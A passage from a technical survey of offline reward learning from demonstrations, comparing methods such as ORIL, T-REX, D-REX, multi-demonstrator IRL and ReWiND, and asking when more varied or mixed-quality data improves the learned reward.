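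This correction requires a value for η, which the user rarely knows. If the value is too high, the formula can exceed 1, and the model can keep lowering the loss indefinitely by pushing R towards 1. Xu and Denil prevent this by putting a floor under the estimated loss on failures, since a true average loss can't be negative. The published algorithm for ORIL has no such floor, and Żołna and colleagues set η to 0.5 for every task, although only about a quarter of the robot-arm episodes were successful.

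Counting successful episodes can also give the wrong η, because the loss averages over individual time steps. In one dataset of mostly poor robot behaviour from *Cross-Embodiment Offline Reinforcement Learning for Heterogeneous Robot Datasets* (2026), a small fraction of episodes were good, but they lasted much longer than the others and so made up about 30 per cent of the time steps.

The correction also assumes that the demonstrations are typical of all successes. If an unlabelled episode contains a perfect stack built with a grip that no demonstrator used, d_E and the reward are both zero for that grip, whatever the value of η. A wider range of unlabelled behaviour makes such successes more likely, and relabelling the mixture doesn't remove the problem.

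Even so, the correction raised ORIL's average return from 173 to 214 on the Slide task and from 232 to 257 on Stack Banana. Both versions trained the policy on the same recordings with the same algorithm, so the gain must come from the reward model.

### Irrelevant cues and early frames

*Task-Relevant Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Żołna, Reed and colleagues, 2019) introduces TRAIL, a method that discourages the classifier from relying on irrelevant details. It uses two sets of images, one from expert episodes and one from the learning agent's, that differ only in ways unrelated to the task. The opening frames of each episode usually work, because the arm hasn't done anything yet. If the classifier's accuracy on these images is at least one half, training reverses the loss on them, so the classifier unlearns whatever cue it was using.

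They tested this online with simulated arms and 100 human demonstrations per task. In one test, the expert's gripper was a different colour from the agent's. A GAIL agent got worse at lifting a block, while the TRAIL agent solved the task and outperformed the expert. GAIL also failed on some tasks where nobody had introduced a false cue, apparently because the classifier had picked up details such as the positions of other objects.

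Varied data can make this problem worse. If the demonstrations come from one workshop and the unlabelled recordings from ten, lighting alone may distinguish the demonstrations from the recordings. Opening frames can reveal this cue, but not one that appears only later in the episode. The version of ORIL that did poorly on Stack Banana applied this constraint to the first ten observations of each episode.

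Demonstrations also contain steps that should earn no reward, such as reaching for a block before stacking it. Konyushkova, Żołna and colleagues (2020), in *Semi-supervised reward learning for offline reinforcement learning*, propose time-guided rewards, which label the first t₀ steps of every demonstration 0 and the later steps 1. All unlabelled steps start with the label 0. A refined version splits the episodes into two halves and trains a model on each. Each model then relabels the half it didn't train on, to avoid reinforcing its own errors, and the new labels are used to train the next pair of models. Successes in the unlabelled set can gain positive labels this way.

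The refined method was among the best on all four robot-arm tasks. Repeating the relabelling did little for the best policies but improved the worst ones, so a poor choice of settings mattered less. However, a single cut-off assumes that demonstrators work at a similar pace. If one finishes at step 100 and another at step 300, any t₀ will mislabel many steps for at least one of them.

### How ORIL responds to more and worse data

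Żołna and colleagues also tested ORIL on nine tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, in which simulated bodies walk, swim or handle objects, using datasets of 40 to 3,000 episodes. They counted the top fifth of episodes by true return as good, and chose about one in ten of these as demonstrations. Fish Swim had a single demonstration and Humanoid Run had 53. ORIL beat both forms of behaviour cloning on five tasks, roughly matched cloning of all the data on three, and lost on one.

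Extra unlabelled episodes helped ORIL more consistently than they helped cloning of all the data, which sometimes got worse.

Żołna and colleagues then doubled the datasets for four tasks by adding episodes from poor policies. They kept the demonstrations the same and put all the new episodes in the unlabelled set.

| Task | ORIL, original data | ORIL, with poor episodes added | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
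| Finger Turn Hard | 406 | 446 | +10% |
| Walker Walk | 829 | 836 | +1% |
| Fish Swim | 518 | 448 | −13% |
| Humanoid Run | 349 | 254 | −27% |

When the data covered a wider range of quality, behaviour cloning on all of it did worse on every task, dropping from 396 to 248 on Walker Walk. ORIL was clearly more robust, but the wider range didn't reliably improve its results. Żołna and colleagues attribute this robustness to the policy algorithm, which uses the learned rewards to filter out poor actions.

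The fixed η may have contributed to the losses. Doubling a dataset by adding failures halves the true share of successes, so a setting of 0.5 becomes even less accurate. In the four-state example, adding only crushed blocks lowers the correct η from 0.6 to 0.3. The rewards for holding a block and finishing a stack stay at 0.6 and 1 if η is set correctly, but both rise to 1 if it is fixed at 0.5, so the model rewards progress as much as completion. The experiment didn't test whether this happened on Humanoid Run.

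In another experiment, ORIL performed about equally well whether 10 per cent, 25 per cent or all of the good episodes served as demonstrations. Making an episode a demonstration changes its label in reward training but not the recordings available to the policy. ORIL did no better even when all the good episodes were demonstrations and none of them carried a negative label. Żołna and colleagues conclude that the reward model generalises well from very few demonstrations. But the policy algorithm may also have been tolerant enough of reward errors to hide any improvement in the reward.

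### The same data also train the policy

ORIL's gains from extra unlabelled episodes may come partly or wholly from policy learning, since more varied data can help a policy even when the true reward is known. *Can Expert Demonstration Guarantee Offline Performance in Sparse Reward Environment?* finds that expert data perform poorly in tasks that rarely give a reward. Offline RL performance was proportional to the share of rewarded experience in the data multiplied by the diversity of the trajectories, but increasing one tended to reduce the other.

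Diversity helps policies partly through stitching, in which offline RL combines good parts of different episodes. Suppose one episode shows a clean grip followed by a drop, and another shows a clumsy grip followed by a perfect placement. If the episodes pass through similar states, the algorithm can learn to take the grip from the first and the placement from the second. Asadulaev, Karray and Takac (2025), in *Expert or not?*, give stitching as the reason mixed or poor data typically call for offline RL rather than cloning. The policy could gain from stitching without any change in the reward model.

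This complicates the diversity test that Jarboui and Perchet ran with their algorithm, CAMERON, in *Offline Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2021). ORIL compares the expert with a fixed set of recordings, while CAMERON also compares the expert with states that its current policy would probably visit. It can't run the policy to find these states, so it trains a generator on the recorded data to propose them and runs short simulations in a learned model of the environment. It then alternates between updating the reward and updating the policy, using a pessimistic offline RL algorithm called COMBO for the policy.

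Jarboui and Perchet used three simulated robots, Ant, Half-Cheetah and Hopper. In addition to expert recordings, they supplied recordings of a random policy, of a medium policy that performed about a third as well as the best, or of both. They compared CAMERON with ORIL, and with COMBO trained on the true reward. Less diverse data led to worse policies. Because ORIL's returns fell, they concluded that less diverse data also led to a worse learned reward.

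But COMBO also did far worse with random recordings than with medium ones, even though it had the true reward, so the difficulty of learning a policy from random recordings could explain some or all of ORIL's decline. Random and medium recordings differ in quality as well as diversity, and Jarboui and Perchet didn't measure reward accuracy, which could have separated the effects. They also ran every policy in the real environment during training and kept the best one, which an offline learner can't do.

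Another of their tests, on Half-Cheetah, is more informative about the reward. They removed one source of comparison states at a time from CAMERON's reward training. Removing the stored recordings did the least damage, and removing either source of states from the current policy did more. Jarboui and Perchet suggest that the recordings are less useful because they don't change as the policy changes. This fits the near-miss example, since a policy that imitates the expert imperfectly produces many near misses. The recordings still had an indirect effect because they had trained the generator and the simulator.

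### Changing only the reward model's data

Konyushkova and colleagues ran an experiment that comes much closer to separating the two effects. For each of their four tasks, they had about 8,000 recorded episodes, half of them available for reward learning. They labelled every step of between 16 and 47 successful episodes according to whether the task was complete. They trained one reward model only on these episodes and another on both these and the unlabelled episodes, with every unlabelled step marked 0. Each model then labelled the full dataset for the same offline RL algorithm, so the policies learned from the same recordings.

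The policy sometimes did worse than behaviour cloning when the reward model was trained only on demonstrations. Adding the unlabelled episodes to reward training brought the policy close to one trained on true rewards. The demonstrations-only reward model matched the one trained with unlabelled episodes on just one of the four tasks.

The amount of data also differed, but another test makes quantity a less likely explanation. Konyushkova and colleagues gave the demonstrations-only model up to eight times as many labelled successes. Its policies improved but seldom matched those that used the unlabelled data. The model that used unlabelled data did about equally well with eight times as many labelled successes as with the original number. Successful episodes include negative examples, such as the steps before the block reaches its place, but they don't show a block ending up on the floor.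 Even the enlarged sets were much smaller than the unlabelled set, so the comparison doesn't fully separate variety from quantity.

Konyushkova and colleagues also measured the reward models directly, by labelling between 59 and 101 unlabelled episodes per task as a test set. Successful steps were rare, which made simple accuracy a poor measure. If 5 per cent of steps are successful, a model that always outputs 0 is 95 per cent accurate. They instead used precision, the share of steps marked as successes that are correct, and two measures that combine precision with the share of successes found. The model trained on both labelled demonstrations and unlabelled data had the highest scores. This is good evidence that adding mixed behaviour made the reward model better at telling success from failure, at least on behaviour like that in the dataset. The test episodes came from the same source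 as the training data, so they didn't test unfamiliar behaviour.

The reward models' scores correlated only loosely with the returns of the policies. Models with very high scores reliably led to good policies, but so did some with low scores. The policy algorithm also mattered. With true rewards, D4PG performed reasonably on two tasks and had some success on the other two, but with a learned reward it failed on all four. Critic-regularised regression still did well with a learned reward. Konyushkova and colleagues suggest that it is more robust because it uses rewards only to decide which recorded actions to imitate. In some datasets, offline RL succeeds even with every reward set to zero, so a good return is weak evidence that the reward model is good.

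*SR-Reward* (2025) learns a reward that is higher along the paths demonstrators take most often. Its experiments mixed mediocre demonstrations with expert ones and compared policies trained on the learned reward with policies trained on the true reward from the same data. The policies performed similarly, and the mixed data raised returns, especially for the Walker2D robot. The paper attributes that gain to the larger dataset. These results show that the reward model tolerated mediocre demonstrations, but not that they made it more discriminating.

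ReLOAD, the method in *From Novelty to Imitation* (2025), doesn't use unlabelled data to train its reward model. It trains one network to reproduce the outputs of a fixed, randomly initialised network on expert transitions. The two networks' outputs differ on unfamiliar transitions, and the size of the difference indicates how far a transition is from the expert's behaviour. This avoids false negatives, since no unlabelled success is labelled 0, but it also means more varied unlabelled data can't improve the reward model. If adding such data improves ReLOAD's policies, the improvement must come from policy learning.

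### Learning from graded behaviour

A discriminator reward uses only two labels, so it can't make use of the difference between a clumsy success and a complete failure. Trajectory-ranked reward extrapolation (T-REX) does use it. Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019), in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*, rank demonstrations from worst to best and train a reward model to give higher totals to better ones. If J_i and J_j are the model's total rewards for two trajectories, and j is the better one, the model's probability of ranking them correctly is

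P = exp(J_j)/(exp(J_i) + exp(J_j))

Training minimises −log P over many pairs, where P is the probability the model assigns to the correct order. P is 0.73 when the totals are 1 and 2, and 0.5 when they are equal.

In the four-state example, suppose three episodes all begin with the arm holding a block for five steps. The arm then spends five steps beside a finished stack in the first episode, beside a dropped block in the second and holding a crushed block in the third. Ranking the episodes in that order forces the rewards of the three final states into the same order, so the dropped and crushed blocks no longer tie. But the ranking doesn't determine how much worse crushing a block is, so the model might still assign a higher expected reward to behaviour that saves a little time at a small risk of crushing one.

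Ranked demonstrations also rule out a reward of zero everywhere, which unranked ones can't do. In the theory of Brown, Goo and Niekum, where the reward is a weighted sum of features, each comparison rules out some of the possible weights. They prove that random comparisons shrink the remaining space exponentially. It takes at most log₂(1/(1 − x/100)) comparisons to reduce its volume by x per cent, so about seven are enough for 99 per cent. Real comparisons aren't random in this sense. Ten comparisons between nearly identical pairs of episodes all rule out nearly the same weights, so variety among the trajectories matters more than their number.

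Brown and colleagues tested T-REX on simulated robots that had to run as fast as possible. They trained an agent with the true reward, saved its policy at regular intervals and recorded one trajectory from each saved version. For Half-Cheetah, they used only the worst 9, 12 or 24 trajectories. They trained the reward model on 5,000 pairs of 50-step segments, giving each segment the rank of the trajectory it came from. Some of these labels were wrong, because a poor run can contain a good stretch, but using segments provided far more training examples.

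On the robots and a set of Atari games, the resulting policies often scored more than twice as high as the best demonstration. The reward models also predicted the returns of trajectories that were much better than any in the training data. This tests discrimination more directly than policy return does, because it checks how the model ranks behaviour outside that data. Running is a favourable case, however, because a model that learns from slow runs to reward speed will also rank faster runs correctly. A task such as stacking may need a skill that no poor demonstration contains.

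The rankings in the robot experiments came from the true reward, which is usually unavailable. Brown, Goo and Niekum's disturbance-based reward extrapolation (D-REX) creates rankings automatically. It clones the demonstrator's behaviour, adds increasing amounts of random noise to the cloned policy and records the resulting trajectories. It assumes that trajectories with less noise are better and trains a T-REX reward on this ranking. Features that become more common as noise increases get lower rewards, and features that are equally common at every noise level have little effect. Policies trained on the learned reward could significantly outperform the demonstrator.

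Brown, Goo and Niekum also prove that this kind of improvement is guaranteed if the demonstrator's return falls short of the best possible return by more than ε_Φ + 2e/(1 − γ), where e is the reward model's largest error in any state. The term ε_Φ measures how far the learned policy's behaviour is from the best policy's. With γ = 0.99 and an error of 0.1, the second term is 20, which is a fifth of the highest possible return if rewards lie between 0 and 1. Because e is the largest error, a large error in a single state can remove the guarantee, even if the model is accurate throughout the demonstrations.

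*Imitating the Imperfect* (2026), which proposes a method for demonstrators of different skill levels, objects that in complex tasks, performance may not fall steadily as noise increases. For example, if a cloned policy tends to stop a robot arm just short of the block, the arm might reach it only when noise pushes it forward, and D-REX would then rank the success below the failure. The paper also points out that both ranking methods train a policy against a fixed reward model, which may be wrong in states missing from the demonstrations.

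Neither method is fully offline in its original form. Both train the final policy by trial and error, and D-REX must also run the noisy policies to record them. An offline learner would need some sign of quality in the data it already has. One possibility is the order of the attempts. Brown and colleagues learned good policies from recordings of a gradually improving novice by treating later attempts as better than earlier ones, even though the improvement was uneven.

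## Does it help to mix demonstrators, tasks and environments?

Demonstrations can also differ in the demonstrator, their goal and the environment. Seeing someone pursue the same goal in a different environment gives the learner new evidence about that goal. Adding demonstrators with different goals can make the learned reward inaccurate, even when the environment stays the same, unless the model allows for more than one goal.

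### The same goal in two environments

A single demonstrator leaves one number per state undetermined, and Cao and colleagues showed that a second environment can remove this freedom. Suppose two demonstrators share a reward, but their environments have different next-state rules or they plan with different discount factors. The reward formula of the maximum-entropy model applies to both, so at temperature 1 each state-action pair gives an equation:

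log π₁(a|s) + v₁(s) − γ₁E₁[v₁(s′)] = log π₂(a|s) + v₂(s) − γ₂E₂[v₂(s′)]

The recordings supply the action probabilities, and the unknowns are the state values v₁ and v₂, two numbers per state. Adding a constant to the reward never changes behaviour, so the equations always leave at least one unknown free. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022) prove in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that the two demonstrators reveal the reward up to a constant exactly when only one unknown is left free. This requires the coefficient matrix to have rank 2S − 1, where S is the number of states and the rank is the number of independent equations. The coefficients depend only on the next-state probabilities and the discount factors, so a designer who knows these can check the rank before anyone records a demonstration.

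In the earlier example, where a block is either on the table or on the stack, three rewards fitted one demonstrator equally well. Suppose a second demonstrator works at an unsteady bench, where a stacked block falls back onto the table one step later whatever the arm does. The coefficients then have rank 3, which the test requires for two states. The three rewards make different predictions for this bench.

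| Reward | Places the block when it is on the table | Waits when it is on the stack |
|---|---|---|
| Log-policy reward | 80% | 80% |
| Reward for moving the block | 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| Reward for a standing stack | 71% | 50% |

If the demonstrators want a standing stack, the second demonstrator will place the block 71 per cent of the time, and observing that rate would rule out the other two rewards. The log-policy reward gives every state a value of zero, so it predicts the same action frequencies in any environment, as behaviour cloning would.

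Data from a less patient demonstrator at the original bench would also distinguish the two rewards. With a discount factor of 0.5 instead of 0.9, the demonstrator would place the block 68 per cent of the time under the reward for a standing stack, but still 80 per cent of the time under the log-policy reward. However, the learner has to know both discount factors, and a person's patience is harder to measure than the stability of a bench.

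Rolland and colleagues tested the theory on two versions of a 100-square grid. Each move had a 40 per cent chance of going to a random neighbouring square in one version and a 20 per cent chance in the other. Two demonstrators were enough to recover the reward up to a constant, whether they acted in different versions or in the same version with different discount factors. The demonstrators were computed policies, so the learner knew their action probabilities exactly.

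The rank test can give the wrong result when next-state probabilities are estimated, because a tiny error can change a matrix's rank. Rolland and colleagues therefore also give a safety margin. With four actions and discount factors of 0.9, the matrix's distance from failing the test must be more than about two and a half times the estimation error. Two nearly identical workshops may pass the exact test but miss this margin.

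The extra demonstrator brings this kind of benefit mainly when the policy has to work outside the original environment, such as on a bench that nobody has recorded. It adds little in the original environment, because the rewards that fit the first demonstrator already agree there.

Some ambiguity remains however many demonstrators there are. If the state includes the weather, which no action affects, a bonus for sunny days would go to every action alike, so no demonstrator's choices could reveal it. Rolland and colleagues prove that the reward can't be identified, even up to a constant, when the state contains a variable like this. The bonus does no harm to a policy that can't affect the weather either, so they also study a weaker requirement. Under it, demonstrations from two environments are enough for a third if a demonstrator in the third would remove no further ambiguity.

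One experiment used a grid where wind pushed the agent around. Demonstrations from four demonstrators, each with a different wind pattern, weren't enough to identify the reward, but any reward that fitted all four produced an optimal policy under new wind patterns. Adding a fifth demonstrator made no difference. In a model of a firm that decides how much to invest, two demonstrators also left the reward ambiguous until the learner knew that it was a weighted sum of three particular quantities, roughly sales, existing capital and new investment.

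### Different goals under one label

These results hold only if all the demonstrators want the same thing. Suppose one operator builds towers and stacks the block 80 per cent of the time, while another builds rows and stacks it 20 per cent of the time. With equal numbers of recordings, the pooled data show an even split, and a model with a single reward function rates stacking and not stacking as equally good, which matches neither operator's preference. More recordings from the same two people would only reduce the uncertainty around this estimate.

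The result can be worse if the operators demonstrate different parts of the task. The pooled reward then reflects the tower builder's preferences where she made most of the recordings and the row builder's elsewhere. A policy trained on it could start building a tower and then switch to building a row.

Tran and colleagues measured how poorly a single reward fits demonstrators with different goals in their driving, maze and recommender simulations, each with between five and eight demonstrators. They correlated the fitted reward with each demonstrator's true reward in states that only other demonstrators had visited. With 100 recorded decisions per demonstrator, the correlation was between 0.01 and 0.04. With 10,000 decisions each, it was 0.09 for driving, 0.15 for the maze and zero for the recommender. The pooled data covered those states, but the model had no way to represent whose preferences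 the data reflected there.

### Pooling choices without merging goals

Fitting a separate reward to each demonstrator avoids this problem but brings back poor coverage, because each person visits only part of the state space. For demonstrators who share an environment, Tran and colleagues propose a compromise. They build a matrix Θ with a row for each demonstrator and a column for each state-action pair. Each entry is log(π(a|s)/π(a₀|s)), which measures how strongly the demonstrator prefers action a to a fixed reference action a₀ in state s.

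They then assume that this matrix has low rank, so that a few patterns of preference, k in number, generate every row:

Θ = WΦ

The k rows of Φ are patterns that all the demonstrators share, and each row of W holds one demonstrator's weights on those patterns. For example, suppose k = 1 and one demonstrator's entries in two states are 1 and 3. If a second demonstrator was recorded only in the first state, with an entry of 2, their weight must be twice the first demonstrator's, so their entry in the second state must be 6.

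The assumption is about choices rather than rewards, so it can be checked against data. It may not hold even when every reward is a mixture of the same few features, because planning turns rewards into choices non-linearly. In the experiments, setting k too low made the results gradually worse, while setting it too high did little harm.

The method first fits W and Φ to all demonstrators' recordings at once, using a classifier with a penalty on large weights. It then converts choices into rewards by running van der Laan and colleagues' regression once for each of the k patterns. Each demonstrator's reward is a weighted sum of the k results, plus a fixed term set by the normalisation. With 128 demonstrators, this was 4 to 13 times faster than running the regression separately for each one.

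The conversion is approximate because it skips a correction that would have to be computed for each demonstrator. Tran and colleagues compared it with the exact calculation in 12 settings. The exact calculation did better in five, the approximation did better in five, and there was no clear difference in the other two.

### Directional coverage

Under this assumption, a demonstrator doesn't have to visit every state, but the demonstrators who do visit a state must differ in the patterns they follow. Suppose there are two patterns, one for speed and one for care, and all 1,000 recordings of a certain state come from operators who care only about speed. We can't learn from these recordings how a careful operator would act there. Replacing 50 of them with recordings of careful operators in that state would provide this information without increasing the total.

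Tran and colleagues express this with a matrix for each state s, Σᵢ d(i, s) UᵢᵀUᵢ, where d(i, s) is the share of all records that show demonstrator i in state s, and Uᵢ is a row of numbers describing that demonstrator's position among the patterns. Its eigenvalues measure how much data the state has in each direction. In the example, the direction that separates careful from careless operators has an eigenvalue of zero until the careful operators appear.

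Their guarantee summarises coverage over all states in one number:

c₀ = min Σ d(i, s)‖Δ(i, s)‖² / ‖Δ‖²

The minimum runs over the errors Δ that could remain in the estimate of Θ, which the low-rank assumption restricts. If one of these errors affects only choices that nobody recorded, the data can't expose it and c₀ is zero. If c₀ is positive, then with probability at least 1 − δ and for large n, the error satisfies

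‖Θ̂ − Θ‖ ≲ (1/c₀) √(kν log(2(N + SA)/δ)/n)

where n is the number of records, N the number of demonstrators, S the number of states and A the number of actions. The factor ν is larger when one demonstrator or one state dominates the dataset, and the symbol ≲ hides constants that depend on A and on how strong preferences can be. Four times as many records halve the bound. If c₀ is a tenth as large, the bound is ten times as large, and it takes 100 times as many records to make up for this.

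In a new environment, the error in a policy's predicted value is proportional to the error in Θ divided by 1 − γ. It also depends on how much time the policy spends where small errors about choices become large errors about reward. The regret, or the true return lost by following the learned policy instead of the best one, is at most the sum of the two policies' error bounds.

Tran and colleagues give an example with two demonstrators and two states in which nobody records the second demonstrator in the second state, yet c₀ is at least 1/76. The condition is sometimes stricter than necessary. In the example with entries 1, 3 and 2, c₀ is zero even though simple arithmetic gives the missing entry, 6. The theorem must hold for noisy estimates, so it must also rule out errors that fit the low-rank pattern only roughly.

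### The deletion experiment

To check that direction matters and not just volume, Tran and colleagues removed recordings of the demonstrators who contributed most to the best-covered direction in some states. In matched control states, they removed the same number of recordings without regard to direction, and in a third group of states they removed none. They then refitted the model and measured how much the error had grown in the targeted direction.

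The error grew steadily as they deleted more of the targeted recordings. It grew more than in the control states, mainly in the targeted direction. The control states lost just as many recordings, so a smaller sample can't explain the difference. Few other experiments on diversity and reward learning separate variety from quantity this cleanly. The test measures errors about choices, and the method computes rewards from those choices, so the test supports the proposed mechanism more directly than it supports any claim about the final ranking of behaviour.

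### Rewards outside a demonstrator's own data

The table gives correlations with the true reward for 128 demonstrators, comparing shared patterns with the separate fitting described earlier. The correlations are again measured in states that only other demonstrators had visited. "Four clusters" is a method that sorts the demonstrators into four groups and learns a reward for each.

| Environment | Decisions per demonstrator | Shared patterns | Separate | Four clusters |
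|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving | 500 | 0.88 | 0.74 | 0.88 |
| Driving | 100 | 0.84 | −0.10 | 0.82 |
| Maze | 500 | 0.53 | 0.39 | 0.24 |
| Maze | 100 | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.20 |
| Recommender | 500 | 0.78 | 0.18 | 0.35 |
| Recommender | 100 | 0.74 | 0.13 | 0.34 |

The negative figure for driving means that separate rewards tended to run opposite to the true reward outside the demonstrator's own data. With 10,000 decisions per demonstrator, separate fitting did almost as well as using shared patterns in the driving task, because each driver had by then met most kinds of situation. It still did worse in the other two tasks. In the recommender system, for example, users lose interest in a topic after clicking on it several times, so a user who likes sport seldom reaches the states where another user has grown tired of music.

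Tran and colleagues also used the recommender to test policies in a changed environment. They made each user's favourite topic appear less often, which pushed good policies into states that the user had rarely or never visited. They scored each policy as a percentage of the best possible return. For each additional tenth of its time that a policy spent in unvisited states, its score fell by 17.6 points with separately fitted rewards and by 17.1 points with IQ-Learn, another method fitted to each user alone. With shared patterns, the score rose by an estimated 2.6 points, but the confidence interval (−3.2 to 8.3) included zero. Behaviour cloning was competitive in the original environment but got worse as the environment changed.

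These results are strong, but the test conditions suited the method. All three environments are synthetic, every true reward is a weighted sum of four features, and the researchers chose the demonstrators in the smaller groups so that their goals covered all four. They also adjusted the true rewards to satisfy the normalisation the learner assumes, so a wrong normalisation couldn't cause errors. The policy test used only the recommender, where separate fitting had been weakest. Real demonstrators may not share a small set of patterns, and nobody has tested the method on recordings of real people.

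### Cues that come with the source

Even when demonstrators share a goal, a reward model can learn the wrong one if something irrelevant always accompanies success. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) calls this reward confusion and illustrates it with CoinRun, a video game in which the coin is always at the right-hand end of the level. A reward for running right and a reward for getting the coin fit demonstrations from these levels equally well. Adding a few levels with the coin elsewhere would distinguish the two rewards, which adding a hundred players on the same levels would not do.

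*Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022) systematically studied this kind of error in reward models trained on comparisons between pairs of behaviours. Irrelevant features, noisy comparisons and missing information about the state all made the error worse. Policies trained on the faulty rewards moved away from the behaviour in the training data and towards behaviour that earned a high learned reward but a low true one. Comparisons are different evidence from demonstrations, so the effects may not be the same size in reward models learned from demonstrations, but the CoinRun ambiguity arises with both.

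Pooling can create such cues even when none exists in any single source. *Learning Causally Invariant Reward Functions from Diverse Demonstrations* (Ovinnikov, Bykovets and Buhmann, 2024) points out that when recordings from several experts share the label "expert", each expert's habits become correlated with that label. The reward model can then reward the habits of whoever supplied the most recordings. In the paper's causal analysis, habits affect actions and actions affect the next state, so a model that scores states without the actions can also mistake signs of a particular expert for signs of good performance. ORIL's reward model scores states alone.

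Their remedy keeps the sources apart during training and penalises features that don't fit all of them. For each source e, training minimises

−E_e[log p(ξ)] + λ‖E_e[φ] − E_p[φ]‖²

and adds up the results. Here ξ is a trajectory, p is the distribution of trajectories that the reward model predicts, and φ is a set of features computed by a neural network. E_e is an average over the source's recordings, E_p is an average over the model's predictions, and λ sets the strength of the penalty.

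Suppose operator A approaches the block from the left in 90 per cent of episodes and operator B in 10 per cent, and both always finish the stack. If A supplies nine recordings for every one of B's, 82 per cent of the pooled episodes contain an approach from the left, and a model can match this figure by rewarding that approach. The squared mismatch between this pooled rate and each operator's own rate is 0.006 for A and 0.52 for B. The finished stack has no mismatch for either operator, so the penalty pushes the network to stop rewarding the approach and keep rewarding the stack.

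Ovinnikov and colleagues first tested the penalty on a grid where demonstrators took three routes to the same goal, and one route was recorded far more often than the others. Ordinary maximum-entropy IRL fitted its reward to the recorded routes, while the penalised version produced a smoother reward that reflected all three.

They then learned rewards for five simulated robots, randomly changed the robots' body masses and trained new policies on those rewards. The table shows the true returns for AIRL, an online IRL method that uses a classifier much as GAIL does. The smoothness penalty, a standard way to stop a network's output from changing too sharply, doesn't distinguish between experts.

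| Robot | No penalty | Smoothness penalty | Causal-invariance penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 581 | 1,194 | 1,880 |
| Walker2D | −3 | 3,388 | 4,163 |
| Hopper | 78 | 3,383 | 3,335 |
| HalfCheetah | 2,046 | 4,389 | 4,478 |
| Humanoid | 4,452 | 1,789 | 5,108 |

Training with the causal-invariance penalty worked better than training with no penalty on every robot, but on Hopper and HalfCheetah the smoothness penalty did about as well, so some of the gain may come from preventing overfitting in general. The returns also varied widely between runs, and Ovinnikov and colleagues chose the penalty's strength separately for each robot. The demonstrations were varied by adding random noise to a trained policy's actions, which is a poor imitation of experts with different habits. The method also runs its policy in the environment during training, so these results don't show how it would perform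 offline.

### Separating the goal from the style

A reward model can also keep each demonstrator's habits instead of discarding them. *Joint Goal and Strategy Inference across Heterogeneous Demonstrators via Reward Network Distillation* (2020) models a demonstrator's reward as a combination of a shared task reward and a strategy reward specific to that demonstrator. The paper argues that varied demonstrators reveal the task reward better than a single strategy could. In its experiments, the learned task reward correlated highly with the true one, and policies trained on a demonstrator's reward reproduced that demonstrator's strategy.

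The 2023 paper *Learning from Offline Heterogeneous Demonstrations via Reward-Policy Distillation* presents DROID, an offline method that also separates shared rewards from individual ones and splits the policy the same way. It is unrelated to the large 2024 robot dataset of the same name. *Curating Demonstrations using Online Experience* (2025) cites both.

The data alone can't determine how to split each operator's reward into shared and individual parts, because anything in the shared part could instead be included in every individual part. A natural rule is to choose the split that minimizes the sum of the squared individual parts. Suppose one operator values an approach from the left at 2 and another values it at −2. If the shared value is 0, the individual parts are 2 and −2, and their squares add up to 8. If the shared value is 2, the individual parts are 0 and −4, and their squares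 add up to 16. The rule therefore favors a shared value of 0, which correctly treats the approach as a matter of style.

If nine operators prefer the left and one prefers the right, the same rule gives the approach a shared value of 1.6. If all ten prefer the left, the whole preference becomes part of the task reward. A split therefore needs demonstrators whose habits differ, and it works best when no habit dominates.

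### When another source is worth adding

More demonstrators don't necessarily bring more information. When Tran and colleagues increased the number of demonstrators from 8 to 128, with 500 decisions from each, the correlation outside a demonstrator's own data stayed at 0.78 in the recommender and fell slightly in the other two environments. The first eight already covered the main differences in goals. Extra demonstrators did help when the method learned the patterns from one group and applied them unchanged to newcomers. Enlarging the first group from 8 to 128 improved the newcomers' correlation by about 0.15.

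The cluster method's results show when similar demonstrators are useful. In the driving task with 100 decisions per demonstrator, its correlation rose from 0.30 with eight demonstrators to 0.82 with 128, because each cluster then had enough data. In the maze with 500 decisions per demonstrator, it fell from 0.32 to 0.24. Four groups could describe the drivers well but were too crude for the people in the maze, even with more data.

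For the block-stacking arm, another operator who builds the same tower at the same bench mainly reduces sampling noise, unless that operator has different habits. Demonstrations at an unsteady bench can show what the reward is for, which matters if the arm will later work at other benches. An operator who builds rows can help fill gaps in the tower builder's data if the recordings show who made them and the two operators share some preferences, such as a careful grip. If the recordings are unlabeled and the model can't sort them, the row builder's choices count as evidence against building towers.

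## Do large robot and language reward models show the same pattern?

ORIL and T-REX learn a separate reward model from scratch for each task. Newer robot reward models use one network to score many tasks, and most of them start from a vision-language model, a network already trained on large collections of images and text. The reward model takes a video and a written instruction, such as "put the red bowl on the blue plate", and scores how well the robot is carrying out the instruction.

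These models also lack examples of failure. Open X-Embodiment, which pools about a million recordings from 22 kinds of robot, consists mainly of successful demonstrations. Failures take up robot time and can damage hardware. *Position* (Tian, Wu and Bajcsy, 2026) adds that researchers who build imitation datasets usually filter out the failures that do occur.

The usual training target is progress. In a successful video of T frames, frame t gets the value t/T, so the frame halfway through gets 0.5. A network trained only on successes can fit this target well by raising its output as the video goes on, whatever the robot does. To learn to recognize actual progress, it needs examples in which progress stalls or reverses.

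### Failures made from successes

*ReWiND* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2025) creates such examples by playing part of a successful video backwards. If the robot has just grasped a cup, the reversed frames look as if the robot has dropped it. From a ten-frame video, ReWiND might keep the first six frames and then add frames 5, 4 and 3, with targets that rise to 0.6 and fall back to 0.3. It also pairs videos with unrelated instructions and sets the target to 0 for every frame.

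The network learned from five demonstrations of each of 20 simulated tasks, plus about 356,000 Open X-Embodiment recordings. Zhang and colleagues tested it on 17 other tasks. They measured whether the reward rose steadily during successful demonstrations, and whether it ranked failed, nearly successful and successful attempts in the right order. Both scores in the table are rank correlations, where 1 means a perfect order and 0 means no relation.

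| Version of ReWiND | Progress in successful videos | Ranking of attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Full version | 0.79 | 0.82 |
| No rewound videos | 0.69 | 0.56 |
| No Open X-Embodiment recordings | 0.64 | 0.76 |
| No paraphrased instructions | 0.66 | 0.62 |
| Position of every frame supplied | 0.85 | 0.71 |

Recordings of other robots and tasks mainly helped the model follow progress in unfamiliar tasks, while rewound videos mainly helped it rank attempts. Rewinding adds no new recordings, so its effect can't come from having more of them. But paraphrasing the instructions helped ranking almost as much, even though it creates no failures. The test was also small, with two videos of each quality level per task.

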